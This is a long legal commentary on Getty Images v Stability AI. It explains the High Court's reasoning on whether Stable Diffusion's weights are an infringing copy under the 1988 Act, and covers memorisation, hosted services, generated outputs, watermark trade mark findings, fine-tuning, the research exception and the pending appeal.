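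The judge held Stability responsible for distributing version 1.6, version 2 and the XL series through Hugging Face. This would have been secondary infringement if the weights had been infringing copies and Stability had had the required knowledge. She reached the same conclusion about downloads under a licensing programme that had offered XL Turbo on new terms since 14 December 2023. The conclusion did not extend to hosted services such as DreamStudio, because their users never received the weights.

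These findings matter to any developer that trains a model abroad and lets people in the UK download it, even if the developer has no office or servers in the UK and never sends the file to anyone there itself. If a higher court decided that a model's weights could be an infringing copy, the download would satisfy the import condition, and the dispute would then be about the developer's own dealings and knowledge.

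### What Stability knew

Stability's defence was that it did not know or believe that the model reproduced any of the training images. This did not address Getty's claim that copying during training made the weights an infringing copy, even if they stored no images. The judge therefore considered what Stability knew about the training.

The judge found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that works of this kind were protected by copyright and that some uses of them required the owner's consent. It also knew, or had reason to believe, that the training data came from the web without such consent and included pictures with Getty's watermark. One witness, Mr Wagrez, said he had understood it was "problematic having Getty Images in the dataset".

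Stability's internal messages supported these findings. In June 2022, before the first public release, its founder Emad Mostaque took part in a discussion about getting "watermarks out of the dataset". The participants expected people to complain that the company had trained the model on their work without paying. They also thought that, depending on "the PR/legal fight", Stability might be able to train only on public domain works. In February 2023 another employee, Joe Penna, emailed that Stability was finding its models in development "not releasable" because of problems that included copyright. He was referring to models that replicated logos and artworks, so his email is weaker evidence of whether the training itself was lawful.

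The messages show that people at Stability expected a legal dispute, but not that they expected to lose. The judge did not treat this uncertainty as a defence. She made findings about what Stability knew about the data and the need for consent, without asking whether it had correctly predicted how a court would interpret section 27. This is consistent with the UK Parliament record, in which Lord Beaverbrook explained in 1988 that a claimant would not have to prove that the defendant understood the implications of dealing in infringing copies.

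After the trial, the parties gave the judge an agreed decision tree showing how the answer to each question affected the next. It indicated that Stability admitted having the required knowledge if Getty's interpretation of the Act was correct. The judge had not understood this to be Stability's position at the trial, so she made her own findings.

Getty had also sent a letter of claim, dated 16 January 2023, alleging that the training data for models available through DreamStudio had included 12 million links to its content, used without consent. Stability had known about Getty's allegations for almost 11 months when it offered XL Turbo on its new licensing terms.

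## Why the High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy

By the end of the trial, the only copyright question left was whether an article is an infringing copy if making it involved infringing copies but it never contained one. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that it is not.

The judge's decision depended partly on the wording of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* and partly on what a trained model is. She thought she could not decide the point without clearly understanding Stable Diffusion, so this part of her judgment begins with the technical evidence.

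### What the weights contain

The parties gave the judge an agreed technical primer, which explains how training changes the weights. Each image goes through the same steps:

1. A program called an autoencoder compresses the image into a smaller "latent" version.
2. The training software adds a random amount of noise to this version.
3. The network receives the noisy version and the image's caption, and predicts what the noise was.
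4. The software measures the error in the prediction and works out which small change to the weights would reduce it most.
5. It combines the changes for a small group of images, called a batch, adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch.

Unless the dataset contains duplicates, the software returns to an image only after working through the rest of the dataset, so a single image has a limited effect. Suppose a batch includes many photographs of sunsets over the sea, and one of them also shows a red lighthouse. Most of the photographs have a bright band along the horizon, so they lead to similar changes to the weights. The change that would help the network with the lighthouse can be outweighed by the changes for all the other images. According to the primer, training progresses most efficiently when many images share a pattern. This may help explain why the model could generate distorted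 Getty watermarks, since the same banner appeared in so many training images.

Professor Brox, Stability's technical expert, said that a diffusion model learns the statistics of patterns associated with the words in the captions rather than storing the images. Getty did not challenge this evidence. Experts on both sides agreed that the weights "do not directly store the pixel values associated with billions of training images".

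Brox supported his view by comparing file sizes. The downloaded images in the LAION-5B dataset take up around 220 terabytes, while the weights of the earliest versions take up 3.44 gigabytes. If the weights were divided evenly among the dataset's 5.85 billion images, each image would get about 0.6 bytes, which is less than a computer normally uses to store one letter. The average downloaded image takes up about 37,600 bytes. The developers trained each version on only part of LAION-5B, so the true average for the weights was higher, but even with a tenth of the images it would have been only about six bytes per image.

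These figures show that the weights cannot store all the training images, as Brox claimed, but they do not rule out that the weights store some. A thousand average images, kept whole, would take up about 38 megabytes, or roughly 1% of the file. The average space per image would be the same whether the space was divided equally among all the images or taken up by only a few. Copyright protects each work separately, so the owner of one photograph does not need to prove anything about the billions of others.

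The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce pictures distinct from its training images, but also pictures that are nearly identical to one of them or derive from one in whole or in part. According to the primer, a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images. The presumed main cause is repetition, either because the dataset contains many copies of an image or because the developers train on the dataset too many times. The risk is greatest for unusual images, whose patterns the network cannot easily represent together with those of other images. Engineers try to avoid memorisation because a model that relies on it performs poorly on new prompts.

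None of this helped Getty, because it did not allege that the weights contained a copy of any of its works, or suggest that the training had given priority to any particular photograph. The judge recorded that she had no evidence that the model had memorised a Getty work through over-exposure to it, or that any generated image derived from one. Getty maintained that it did not have to prove any of this. Taylor Wessing (2025) said it did not know why Getty had chosen this approach.

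### Getty's reading of section 27 and Stability's

Getty argued that it needed only to pass the hypothetical making test in section 27(3), which refers to an article's "making" and not to its contents. According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), Getty started from the agreed facts that training had involved reproducing the photographs by storing them and that the weights took their final form only through repeated exposure to them.

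Getty pointed out that section 27 does not require an article to still contain a copy after the article is made. It also argued that section 17 covers transient copies, so it did not matter that the training processors held each photograph only briefly.

Stability replied that an infringing copy must be a copy. It accepted that an article might contain a copy only briefly, but said it must have contained one at some point. It called Getty's interpretation "exorbitant" and said the model had "never had the slightest acquaintance with a UK Copyright Work". Getty sometimes described Stability as arguing that an article must keep its copy for good, but the judge said this misdescribed Stability's argument. Both sides accepted that an article could lose its copy and still have been an infringing copy, but they disagreed about whether an article that had never contained a copy could qualify.

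Both sides, especially Stability, offered the judge comparisons with more familiar situations. She found all of them too controversial to be useful and declined to discuss them.

### Whether an infringing copy has to be a copy

The judge began with the phrase "infringing copy". Getty had argued that its ordinary meaning mattered little, because section 27(1) requires courts to interpret the phrase in accordance with that section. The judge disagreed, relying on *G4S v G4S Trustees*, a 2018 case about the definition of "pensionable service" in a 1995 Act. In that case, Mr Justice Nugee said that the ordinary meaning of a defined expression can help a court understand its definition, because the expression is "seldom an arbitrary label".

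The judge thought the word "copy" was not arbitrary, since the purpose of the Act is to protect against copying. She concluded that the meaning of copying in section 17 also applied to "infringing copy", so an article that had never contained a reproduction of a work could not be an infringing copy of it.

The patent and trade mark firm Carpmaels & Ransford disagreed with this conclusion in *Getty v Stability AI* (2026). The firm accepts that the decision seems logical on the ordinary meaning of the phrase, but argues that the judge overlooked the word "also" in section 27(3), which provides that an article is "also" an infringing copy if it meets the test for imports. In the firm's view, this makes the import test an equal and alternative definition, which an article can satisfy whether or not it ever contained a copy.

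The word "also" in section 27(3) refers back to section 27(2), which covers articles whose making infringed UK copyright. Section 27(3) adds imported articles whose making would have infringed it. Both subsections use "making" in the same way, so "also" does not show whether the articles in either group have to be copies.

Getty has a better argument from the wording, which Slaughter and May's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) identified as an obvious point for an appeal. Parliament defined "infringing copy" entirely by how an article was made, and it chose the words "an article" rather than "a copy". On Getty's reading, the judge added a condition that Parliament had left out.

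The best answer to Getty's reading is section 17(1), which defines "copying and copies" for the whole of that Part of the Act, including the rules on imports. A court can apply sections 17 and 27 together, using section 17 to decide whether something is a copy and section 27 to decide whether that copy is infringing. On Getty's reading, the word "copy" in "infringing copy" would have no effect.

Taylor Wessing also found the judge's interpretation difficult to fault. In its view, the rules on secondary infringement concern dealings in copies, so it does not matter whether someone used a copy to make an article. The firm warned that Getty's interpretation could extend to any article made using an infringing work at any stage.

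Suppose a factory abroad designs engine parts with pirated software. Running the program makes a temporary copy in the computer's memory, which section 17 treats as copying. If any infringement during the making of an article were enough to make it an infringing copy, the engine parts would be infringing copies of the software when they reached the UK, even though they contain none of it. An importer who knew about the piracy could then be liable for importing them.

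Getty could reply that its photographs had a much closer connection with the finished product because they determined the model's weights. That is a real difference, but section 27 does not say how close the connection must be, so the court would have had to invent a test. Under the judge's interpretation, the court only needs to ask whether the article has ever contained a copy.

Taylor Wessing was less convinced by the judge's other ruling on the wording, that an article can be intangible. She had reached it by asking what an infringing copy could be, and the firm thought this left the word "article" with no separate role, contrary to the wording and structure of the Act. The two rulings are in some tension, because the judge used "copy" to determine the meaning of "article" although she would not let the definition in section 27 deprive "copy" of its own meaning.

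### The memory chip in Sony v Ball

Both sides relied on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 High Court case about a random access memory (RAM) chip, which a computer uses to hold data temporarily. Mr Justice Laddie held that the chip could be an infringing copy even though it had held a copy of Sony's work for only a fraction of a second.

Getty relied on his explanation that an article becomes infringing "because of the manner in which it is made", and that the definition does not require the article to keep the copy. Getty argued that its own case was stronger because its photographs were copied while Stability was making the model, whereas the chip already existed when the data arrived. According to Getty, the model was therefore an infringing copy as soon as it existed.

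The judge called this argument "entirely misconceived". Laddie had also said that the chip was an infringing article only for a short time, which she understood to mean while it contained the copy. The weights had never contained a copy. It was not enough that copying took place while the model was being made.

If the processors that trained Stability's model had been in the UK, their memory chips would have been infringing copies under *Sony v Ball* for as long as they held the photographs. But the chips stayed in Amazon's data centres, and the people who downloaded Stable Diffusion received a file of numbers that the processors had calculated, not the chips.

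Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's conclusion is consistent with *Sony v Ball*, but that decision did not require it. The chip in that case had plainly contained a copy, so Laddie did not have to consider an article that never contained one. His remark about the manner of making, read alone, favours Getty, while the facts of the case and his comment about the "short time" favour Stability.

The judge accepted that a copy lasting a fraction of a second can make an article an infringing copy. In a case note, Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2025) wrongly suggested that she had distinguished between the brief copying involved in machine learning and the permanent reproduction that copyright law traditionally prohibits.

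### What counts as making the weights

The judge also relied on the meaning of "making". She said that making an intangible article can only mean producing the record of the information in it, not creating that information, because the record is what enters the UK. Training the model creates the information in the weights, and saving the weights produces the record.

On this view, a court applying the hypothetical making test to Stable Diffusion would imagine someone in the UK saving the model's weights, a file of numbers, rather than running the whole training process there. Saving the file does not require any photographs and, if the weights contain none, does not copy any. This reasoning would defeat Getty's claim even if the law did not require an infringing copy to be a copy.

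Carpmaels & Ransford considered this the judge's main error and compared training a model to baking a cake. Making a cake includes choosing and mixing the ingredients, not just taking the sponge out of the oven. In the firm's analogy, the photographs are the model's ingredients, even though nobody can recover them from it afterwards. The firm therefore argued that "making" must include training and the copying that training requires.

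This is the strongest published criticism of the judgment. In ordinary English, making a model means training it, and nobody would call saving the file the difficult or valuable part. Both sides had accepted that training fundamentally alters the weights. The judge explained her distinction only briefly, although it excludes the copying Getty complained about from the test.

The distinction still has some merit. Training software saves its progress in files called checkpoints, and versions 1.1 to 1.4 of Stable Diffusion were checkpoints, so producing the record is a separate step after the calculations. The distinction also works for older technology. When a factory presses a pirated CD, a court looks at the pressing, which copies the music onto the disc, and does not need to look at how the band wrote and recorded the album.

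The CD example also shows why the distinction is weak. Pressing a disc copies the protected work, so a court reaches the same result whether "making" means only the last step or the whole process. But saving a model's weights does not copy the work, so the outcome depends on which meaning the court adopts, and the older cases on imported goods provide little guidance. The judge's interpretation of "copy" has firmer support in the Act than her interpretation of "making".

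### The argument about avoiding UK law

Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane KC, also relied on the purpose of the import rules. She said they should prevent people from avoiding copyright by doing the infringing acts abroad and bringing "the fruits of those acts" into the UK. If a court read section 27 narrowly, a developer could copy millions of photographs in a country with more permissive laws and supply the resulting model to British users.

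The judge answered that the Act protects copyright owners against infringements that involve copying. She said that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended section 27 to cover it, so importing it falls outside the policy of the Act. This answer is close to circular, because the parties disagreed about whether Parliament intended "infringing copy" to cover such a model.

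A better answer would look at what the importer brings into the country. A pirated disc contains the music, so a British listener can play it without buying the original, and blocking its import protects the owner's control over copies of the music. On the facts Getty accepted, downloading Stable Diffusion does not bring any of Getty's photographs into the UK. Getty may still lose business if people generate pictures instead of licensing them, and it told the court that such uses threaten the existence of the creative industries. But that loss comes from competition with a new product, and it is not obvious that Parliament designed the import rules to prevent it.

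Carpmaels & Ransford said the court had exposed a gap in copyright protection by ensuring that the import rules did not cover articles that were never copies. Liu and colleagues called the result "regulatory arbitrage", meaning that developers can train where the law is most lenient and still profit worldwide. They feared that countries would compete to offer weaker rules. However, they wrote that Getty had argued that the model embodied copies of its photographs, which Getty had expressly declined to argue.

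Slaughter and May thought the British government might also be unhappy with the ruling. The prime minister, Sir Keir Starmer, has said he wants AI breakthroughs to happen in the UK, but developers now have a reason to build models abroad and then import them. This incentive comes partly from section 16, which already allowed developers to avoid primary infringement by doing all their copying abroad. The judgment removed the remaining risk from the import rules, at least for models that contain no copies.

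These criticisms support changing the law more strongly than they support a different reading of section 27, because courts may not fill gaps in a statute. Taylor Wessing concluded that Parliament should decide whether to extend liability to models of this kind, particularly as the government was already consulting on copyright and AI. When the High Court allowed Getty to appeal in December 2025, the judge accepted that reasonable lawyers could disagree about her interpretation.

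### Why the ruling does not cover models that have memorised works

The judge dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)". She did not investigate this for each of Getty's photographs, because Getty had not alleged that the weights contained any of them. For this reason, Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubted that the dispute had been purely about the law. He thought it also depended on complex findings of fact and on Getty's concessions, which another claimant would not have to make.

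The law firm A&O Shearman says in the headline of *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* that the protection for foreign models applies only if they do not store or reproduce copyright works. Suppose a photographer proves that the weights of a downloadable model contain a copy of one of her pictures. The judge's main objection would no longer apply, because the model would be an article containing a copy. The judge's narrow interpretation of "making" would not help the developer either, since saving the weights would also save the copy of the picture. The photographer would still have to prove the other conditions for secondary infringement, including what the developer knew.

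Her claim would concern only that picture. The copyright scholar Andres Guadamuz (2025), who agreed with the ruling, complained on his blog TechnoLlama that many of its critics had missed this point. He wrote that models can memorise some of their training data, but that does not mean they contain copies of all of it. Claimants have to show that the model memorised their own work, and Guadamuz expected most works in a training set to fail that test. He called this bad news for almost everyone except Disney, because well-known characters such as Iron Man are more likely to pass.

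Guadamuz also thought that memorisation would mostly be irrelevant unless a model could reproduce the work as an output. An output that closely matches a photograph is probably the best evidence a claimant could obtain, because nobody can find a picture by reading the model's weights. But under section 27 the output would only be evidence, from which the claimant would ask the court to infer that the weights contained a copy of the photograph when they entered the UK.

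The developer would probably reply that weights are only numbers describing patterns. Taylor Wessing thought a claimant could answer that the weights "effectively" store a work, because they contain some representation of it or instructions for drawing it. A court might then compare them to a compressed file. A JPEG does not list pixel values directly either, but software can rebuild the picture from the numbers in it, and it is still a copy. The experts in Getty's case agreed only that the weights do not "directly" store the pixels of billions of images, so a claimant could still make this argument about a single image.

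Taylor Wessing expected the argument to be most likely to succeed if the work was especially original, the model had been over-exposed to it and an output was clearly connected to the work. A court in Munich accepted a similar argument about song lyrics a week after the Getty judgment, although it applied German law.

It is less clear how much of a photograph the weights would have to preserve to count as a copy. The judge had no reason to decide this, because Getty did not allege that the weights contained any copy. The law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn (2025) suggested that her standard for a copy was arguably harder to meet than the one for primary infringement, which can include non-literal copying. Her reasoning does not support a stricter standard, because she took the meaning of "copy" from section 17, which also governs primary infringement and covers reproduction in any material form.

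Taylor Wessing pointed out that if a court did find a copy of a work in a model's weights, anyone who downloaded the weights in the UK would be making another copy there. That would be primary infringement, which does not depend on knowledge, so even an innocent customer of the developer could be liable.

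## Downloads, hosted services, outputs and work done partly in the UK

In its secondary infringement claim, Getty treated Stable Diffusion as something imported into the UK. But many people in the UK use a model trained abroad and import only the pictures it generates. Whether UK copyright applies in those cases depends on where the model runs, who makes the copy and who receives it.

### Downloading the model or using it remotely

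Suppose a designer in Leeds downloads the weights for version 2 of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face and the software from GitHub, a website for sharing code. She runs both on her own computer, so every picture she generates is made in the UK. The judge held that a download like this imports the weights into the UK, but that the weights are not an infringing copy.

If the designer uses DreamStudio instead, she opens an account, buys credits and types a prompt into her browser. Stability's servers abroad run the model and send back four pictures by default. Stability's Developer Platform is similar, but the customer's own software sends the prompts. A British company could build a design app on it without having a copy of the model's weights.

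By the end of the trial, Getty accepted that both services ran outside the UK. The High Court held that using them involved no import on any reading of the Act, so this ruling does not depend on the judge's interpretation of "infringing copy". A photographer who proved that a model's weights contained her picture still could not use the import rules against a service that kept those weights abroad.

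A developer that publishes its weights therefore takes a legal risk that a developer running a hosted service abroad avoids, even if British users receive the same pictures from both. Version 1.6 is hard to classify because the judge included it among the versions that Stability distributed through Hugging Face, but wrote in her account of the facts that Stability had not published that version's weights. If the weights were not published, version 1.6 belongs with the hosted services.

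### Who released version 1

Getty also had to show that Stability had released the weights, and it failed to do so for version 1. CompVis, the German university research group, published versions 1.1 to 1.4 on its own GitHub and Hugging Face pages in August 2022. Getty argued that Stability was nevertheless responsible. Stability had provided the computing power and announced the launch, and its founder had written to a potential backer about "our cutting edge open image model".

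The High Court thought this showed a collaboration, but not that Stability controlled the release. Stability said in its announcements that the researchers had led the work, and it linked to CompVis's pages. The licence listed Robin Rombach, Patrick Esser "and contributors" as the copyright owners. The judge thought Stability's links directed people to the weights but did not make Stability their publisher. For version 2, however, Stability used its own pages and was listed in the licence as a copyright owner.

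In March 2025, Getty expressly gave up the argument that Stability was jointly liable for what the researchers did, so it needed to show that Stability had released the weights itself. The judge said that directing, commissioning or even procuring someone else's act does not make a person directly liable for this kind of infringement.

Getty therefore had no copyright claim over version 1 by either route, because Stability was not responsible for the downloads and its hosted services did not import anything. Another claimant could allege joint liability, but would have to prove more about what the company knew. In *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person who procures an infringement is jointly liable only if they know the essential facts that make the act wrongful.

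### The outputs claim

Getty's outputs claim did not depend on where Stability had trained the model. A court would compare a generated picture with Getty's photograph, without having to decide whether the model's weights were a copy.

Getty ran experiments to support its outputs claim, using prompts based on captions from its websites. The XL series produced a picture of the actor Donald Glover with a distorted Getty watermark. Version 1.6 produced three pictures of the Gabba cricket ground with Getty watermarks, one of them from a prompt ending "Getty Images stock photo". The judge considered these pictures only as evidence about watermarks and did not decide whether they infringed copyright. Getty also did not prove that it owned two photographs of the Gabba, so part of the outputs claim might have failed.

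Getty dropped the claim after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced Getty's examples, but the block did not determine whether the pictures already generated infringed copyright.

A block also has little effect on people who have downloaded the model. Kate Hodesdon, a Stability engineer, told the court that the hosted services check prompts before the model runs and pictures before users receive them. Those checks are separate from the model, which can produce "any output" without them. Someone with the weights on their own computer can run a blocked prompt without going through Stability's servers. The High Court said Stability had retired all the relevant versions by December 2025, but that does not delete copies people have already downloaded.

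If the designer in Leeds generates a close match to a photograph on her own computer, she has clearly made the picture in the UK, and primary infringement does not require her to know about the original. But a coincidental match does not infringe copyright, and she may never have seen the photograph. A court would have to decide whether the model's exposure to the photograph during training is enough to make her picture a copy of it. The judge did not address this.

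### Pictures generated abroad for users in the UK

The position is less clear when a server in Virginia generates the same picture and sends it to Leeds. The server's own copy is probably outside section 16, because it is made and stored in the United States. The fashion retailer Shein sued its rival Temu over product photographs on Temu's UK website. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shein v Temu*, Shein did not pursue a claim that Temu itself had reproduced the photographs, because Temu's servers were outside the UK. Shein's decision is not a ruling, but Getty had abandoned its training claim on a similar basis.

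The designer's computer also makes a copy when it displays the picture. Section 28A of the Act permits some temporary copies, including those that a browser needs to show a web page. In the Shein case, *Roadget v Whaleco* (2026), Mrs Justice Bacon held in the High Court that this exception protected shoppers who viewed Temu's product photographs. Shein had argued that the copies had independent economic value because they helped people decide what to buy. The judge replied that shoppers gained nothing from the copies beyond viewing the photographs, and compared this to looking in a shop window.

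The same reasoning probably protects someone who only looks at a generated picture, but it does not protect someone who saves it, because the exception does not cover copies that last until the user deletes them. People usually generate pictures to keep and use them, so many users of a foreign service will make a lasting copy in the UK. If the picture reproduces a photograph, the user may be liable for that copy.

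A photographer would usually rather sue the company running the service. One possible basis is section 20, which covers communicating a work to the public by electronic transmission. That communication can take place in the UK even if the server is abroad. In *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012), a company sent football data from servers in Germany and Austria to people in the UK. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this use could take place in the UK if the company intended to target people there. The case concerned database right, but English courts take a similar approach to copyright.

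A website does not target the UK merely because people there can open it. Temu admitted that its UK site targeted the UK, but the High Court found no evidence that its sites for other countries did. Mrs Justice Bacon relied on *Lifestyle Equities v Amazon* (2024), a trade mark case in which the Supreme Court held that Amazon's American website had targeted UK shoppers. The site had told them which goods could be delivered to the UK. A developer that advertises in the UK or charges in pounds would therefore struggle to argue that its service was not aimed at the UK.

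Even if the service targets the UK, generating a picture for one customer may not communicate it to "the public", which here normally means a fairly large number of people. The developer could argue that each picture goes to one person and did not exist until that person asked for it. The photographer could reply that section 20 covers making a work available for people to access when they choose, even if nobody does. If a model has memorised her photograph and any customer can obtain it with an ordinary prompt, the service arguably makes it available to all of them. This argument is much weaker if the picture appears only once in thousands of attempts.

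The developer might also argue that it is only a platform. Temu succeeded with this argument because independent merchants had uploaded the photographs. Following a 2021 European ruling about YouTube, the High Court held that a platform infringes only if it does more than provide the means for users to share infringing material, for example by failing to quickly remove a particular item it knows is infringing. Temu's general knowledge that some merchants might infringe was not enough.

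This rule protects intermediaries when someone else is the main person communicating the work, so it fits an AI developer less well. On Temu, a merchant chose a photograph and uploaded it, whereas DreamStudio's pictures come from Stability's own model and the customer receives them. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reported that an adviser to the EU's highest court has suggested Google could be liable for infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot. The adviser's opinion is not a ruling, and UK courts may take new EU judgments into account but are not bound by them.

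The photographer could also argue that the developer authorised the customer's copying. In *ABKCO v Music Collection International* (1995), a foreign company had granted a licence outside the UK for records to be made in the UK. The Court of Appeal held that the company could be liable for authorisation under section 16(2) because the copying was to take place in the UK. A developer in California therefore could not avoid liability merely because it gave its permission there.

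It is harder to prove that the developer authorised the infringement. Authorising means granting, or claiming to grant, the right to do the act, and does not include "mere enablement, assistance or even encouragement". In *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), the House of Lords held that a company selling twin-deck cassette recorders had not authorised buyers to copy music, because it had given them the power to copy without claiming to give them the right. A general-purpose image generator looks similar, since people can use it without copying anyone's work.

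Courts also consider how much control the supplier keeps and whether it tries to prevent infringement. In the Shein case, Mrs Justice Bacon said she would have rejected the authorisation claim even without the exception for temporary copies, partly because Temu banned infringing photographs and had a system for removing them. DreamStudio's terms made users responsible for their pictures, and Stability blocked some prompts. Both facts would help Stability. But a company running a hosted service can check every prompt, so a court might expect more from it than from a company that sells cassette recorders and has no control over them after the sale. If the company did nothing after learning that a particular prompt reproduced a photograph, the photographer's case would be much stronger.

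### Why foreign training was no defence to the trade mark claim

Getty's trade mark claim concerned watermarks shown to people in the UK. Getty had to prove that Stability had used Getty's marks in the UK in the course of trade. The watermarks appeared because of how Stability had trained the model, but Getty did not need to prove that the training was unlawful or took place in the UK.

Both sides agreed that, for each version of the model, Getty had to show that at least one picture with a Getty Images watermark and one with an iStock watermark had probably been generated in the UK. Getty had examples from members of the public but could not show that any came from the UK. The High Court was willing to infer UK use because nothing suggested that the model worked differently in different countries. One of Getty's solicitors had also produced watermarks in the UK with prompts containing the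 phrases "news photo" and "vector art", which the judge thought ordinary users would write.

On this evidence, the judge found that UK users of versions 1.2 to 1.4 had probably seen both watermarks. For version 2, she found this only for the Getty Images watermark. The claims about version 1.6 and the XL series failed. In its main experiments, Getty had tried 2,600 times to produce watermarks with these versions, without success. The judge discounted the pictures of Donald Glover and the Gabba because she did not think real users would write such prompts. Stability's messages also showed that it had worked to remove watermarked images from the training data before releasing XL.

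Stability held more than 243 million pictures generated by DreamStudio users. Getty decided not to ask for them after Stability's solicitors said that transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive. The judge said Getty could have analysed or sampled the pictures and could not now complain about the result. In the Shein case, Temu held records of who had viewed its pages but did not produce them, and the court inferred that some UK shoppers had seen the photographs. Both cases suggest that a claimant can prove UK use without identifying a specific UK user, but that a court will not assume it without any evidence.

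Stability also argued that users controlled what the model produced. Getty's expert, Professor Hany Farid, accepted that a detailed prompt gives the user more control, but added, "I push a button and I lose control over what will come out". The judge agreed with Getty that users do not want watermarks and cannot choose the training data. Only Stability had any meaningful control over whether watermarks appeared.

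She found only narrow infringement, covering iStock watermarks produced by version 1 through Stability's hosted services and Getty Images watermarks like the one on a version 2.1 picture of a Japanese temple garden. She rejected the claim that the watermarks had harmed the reputation of Getty's marks or taken unfair advantage of it. She could not say how often UK users had seen a watermark. In December 2025 the High Court refused Stability permission to appeal against her findings about UK use, saying the evidence supported them.

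For version 1, Getty won on trade marks over the same hosted services for which its import claim had failed. The judge's comments about control do not decide whether a photographer could win a copyright claim over a generated picture. They could help the photographer, though, because they make it harder for a developer to call itself passive. Nobody asks for a watermark, but a user who types in a photograph's full caption may be trying to reproduce the photograph. The judge said that responsibility for a picture might be different if the user had deliberately sought it.

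### Fine-tuning a foreign model in the UK

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of data. Suppose an advertising agency in Manchester downloads a model trained in the United States and fine-tunes it on 500 unlicensed photographs by one photographer. It saves the photographs on its computers and runs the training there. The Act treats storing the photographs as copying, and the agency stores them in the UK, so it infringes unless an exception applies.

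The exception for temporary copies does not cover saved files, so the agency would be liable for the files it saved. The exception might cover the brief copies in the processors' memory, but only if those copies have no independent economic significance and their sole purpose is to enable a lawful use of the photographs. No English court has decided whether commercial training meets those conditions.

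The photographer's claim would cover only the 500 photographs. Fine-tuning in Manchester presumably does not give anyone a new UK claim over the original training in the United States, because the agency does not repeat that copying. The fine-tuned weights could create a separate problem, because repeated training on a small set of pictures makes memorisation more likely. These weights may therefore contain copies of some photographs even if the original weights did not.

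The American developer is unlikely to be liable for the agency's choice of photographs. Stability's licence for version 2 allowed users to fine-tune the model, but only for lawful purposes. On the Shein judgment's approach, allowing users to train the model does not authorise them to copy a particular photographer's work. The developer might be liable if it supplied the photographs or encouraged customers to imitate named photographers with unlicensed copies of their work.

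The agency could also upload the photographs to a fine-tuning service abroad. The copies on the foreign server would probably be outside UK copyright. But if the agency had first saved the photographs in Manchester without permission, that earlier copying would still be an infringement.

### Directing foreign training from the UK

A developer might instead employ engineers in London who choose the training data and start the training on servers in Virginia. No English court has decided where the copying takes place in that situation. It most likely takes place in Virginia, because the servers store the photographs there.

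If a model was trained on a server in Virginia by an engineer in London, a photographer whose work was used could argue that section 16 refers to the right "to do" certain acts in the UK, and that the engineer does something in the UK by typing a command there. The cases on targeting give her limited help. They show that courts do not always treat the server's location as decisive, but they concern services sent to people in the UK, and training in Virginia does not deliver the photographs to anyone in the UK.

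The rule about authorisation probably does not help the copyright owner either. The reasoning in *ABKCO* supports the view that a manager in London who orders copying in Virginia does not infringe UK copyright, although that case did not involve copying abroad.

The engineers could still infringe by making copies on their own computers. The Shein judgment suggests that the exception for temporary copies will usually protect them if they only look at training images in a browser. It would not protect an engineer who saves a folder of sample images to a laptop, which is the kind of copying Getty alleged against the DeepFloyd team but could not prove. A developer that wants to rely on foreign servers therefore has to control what its UK staff download as well as where it trains the model.

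### Storing a dataset in the UK

Suppose an American company trains its model in Virginia but keeps a backup of the training photographs in a data centre near London. The company infringes copyright by making that copy in the UK, unless it has a licence or an exception applies, even though no training takes place there. It is less clear how much compensation a photographer could claim. The company would probably argue that she can recover only for the backup and not for the value of the model it trained abroad.

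The import rules could also apply. Getty's claim under those rules failed because Stable Diffusion's weights do not contain the photographs, but the backup does contain them. A company that knowingly possesses such files in the course of business could commit secondary infringement. In the Shein case, Temu followed the ruling in Getty's case and accepted for the trial that these rules can cover digital image files, but it reserved the right to argue otherwise on appeal.

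Saving a list of links and captions, such as LAION-5B, in London does not copy the photographs, although some of the longer captions might have their own copyright.

### The research exception

Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows people to copy works for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. They must have lawful access to the work and acknowledge the source unless this is impractical. A contract cannot remove this right. A London university could rely on the exception to study patterns in a collection of photographs, but the agency in Manchester could not, because its purpose is commercial.

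The exception also limits what researchers can do with their copies. Without the copyright owner's permission, the university infringes if it gives the copies to someone else or uses them for another purpose. For example, it could not assemble a training set for research and then pass the photographs to a company.

Section 29A does not mention model weights, and no English court has decided whether training a generative model counts as computational analysis under it. If the weights contain no copies, the ban on passing on copies would not obviously stop a university from giving them to a company. But the original copying must have been solely for non-commercial research, which would be hard to show if the company had paid for the training and planned to sell access to the model. Version 1 of Stable Diffusion came from a similar arrangement between university researchers and Stability. If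 the researchers had trained it in the UK, their academic status alone would not have brought the copying within section 29A.

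## The appeal and what would change if Getty Images won

Getty's appeal concerns only the import rules. The issue is whether Stable Diffusion's weights could be an infringing copy of Getty's photographs even though the weights never contained any of them. The ruling will therefore not resolve most of the questions about hosted services, generated pictures or training directed from the UK.

The Court of Appeal heard the case in November 2026 (Pinsent Masons, 2026). In mid-November, the judgment looked likely to come in late 2026 or early 2027. That would be normal, since Popple and Acton (2026), writing for Taylor Wessing, estimated that the court usually decides an appeal within one or two months of the hearing.

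### Why the trial judge gave permission

A party that loses in the High Court needs permission to appeal, which a judge can give if the appeal has a real prospect of success or there is some other compelling reason to hear it. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith thought Getty's appeal met both conditions. The compelling reason was that the point was new and important, and she agreed with Getty that it had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and intangible articles such as software.

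The judge did not suggest that she had changed her mind. In her High Court ruling on permission, she did not necessarily accept that every ground Getty raised had a real prospect of success, but she saw no reason to "salami-slice them", so Getty could raise them all on appeal. Getty had until 3 February 2026 to file the appeal, according to the law firm CMS.

Stability also sought permission to appeal against the trade mark findings. The judge refused, but Stability could still ask the Court of Appeal directly. Popple and Acton thought it might prefer to accept the findings, because its possible grounds were limited and a higher court's ruling on watermarks could be worse for it. If Stability did get permission, the Court of Appeal would also have to consider whether Getty could revive its claim that the watermarks had damaged the reputation of its marks.

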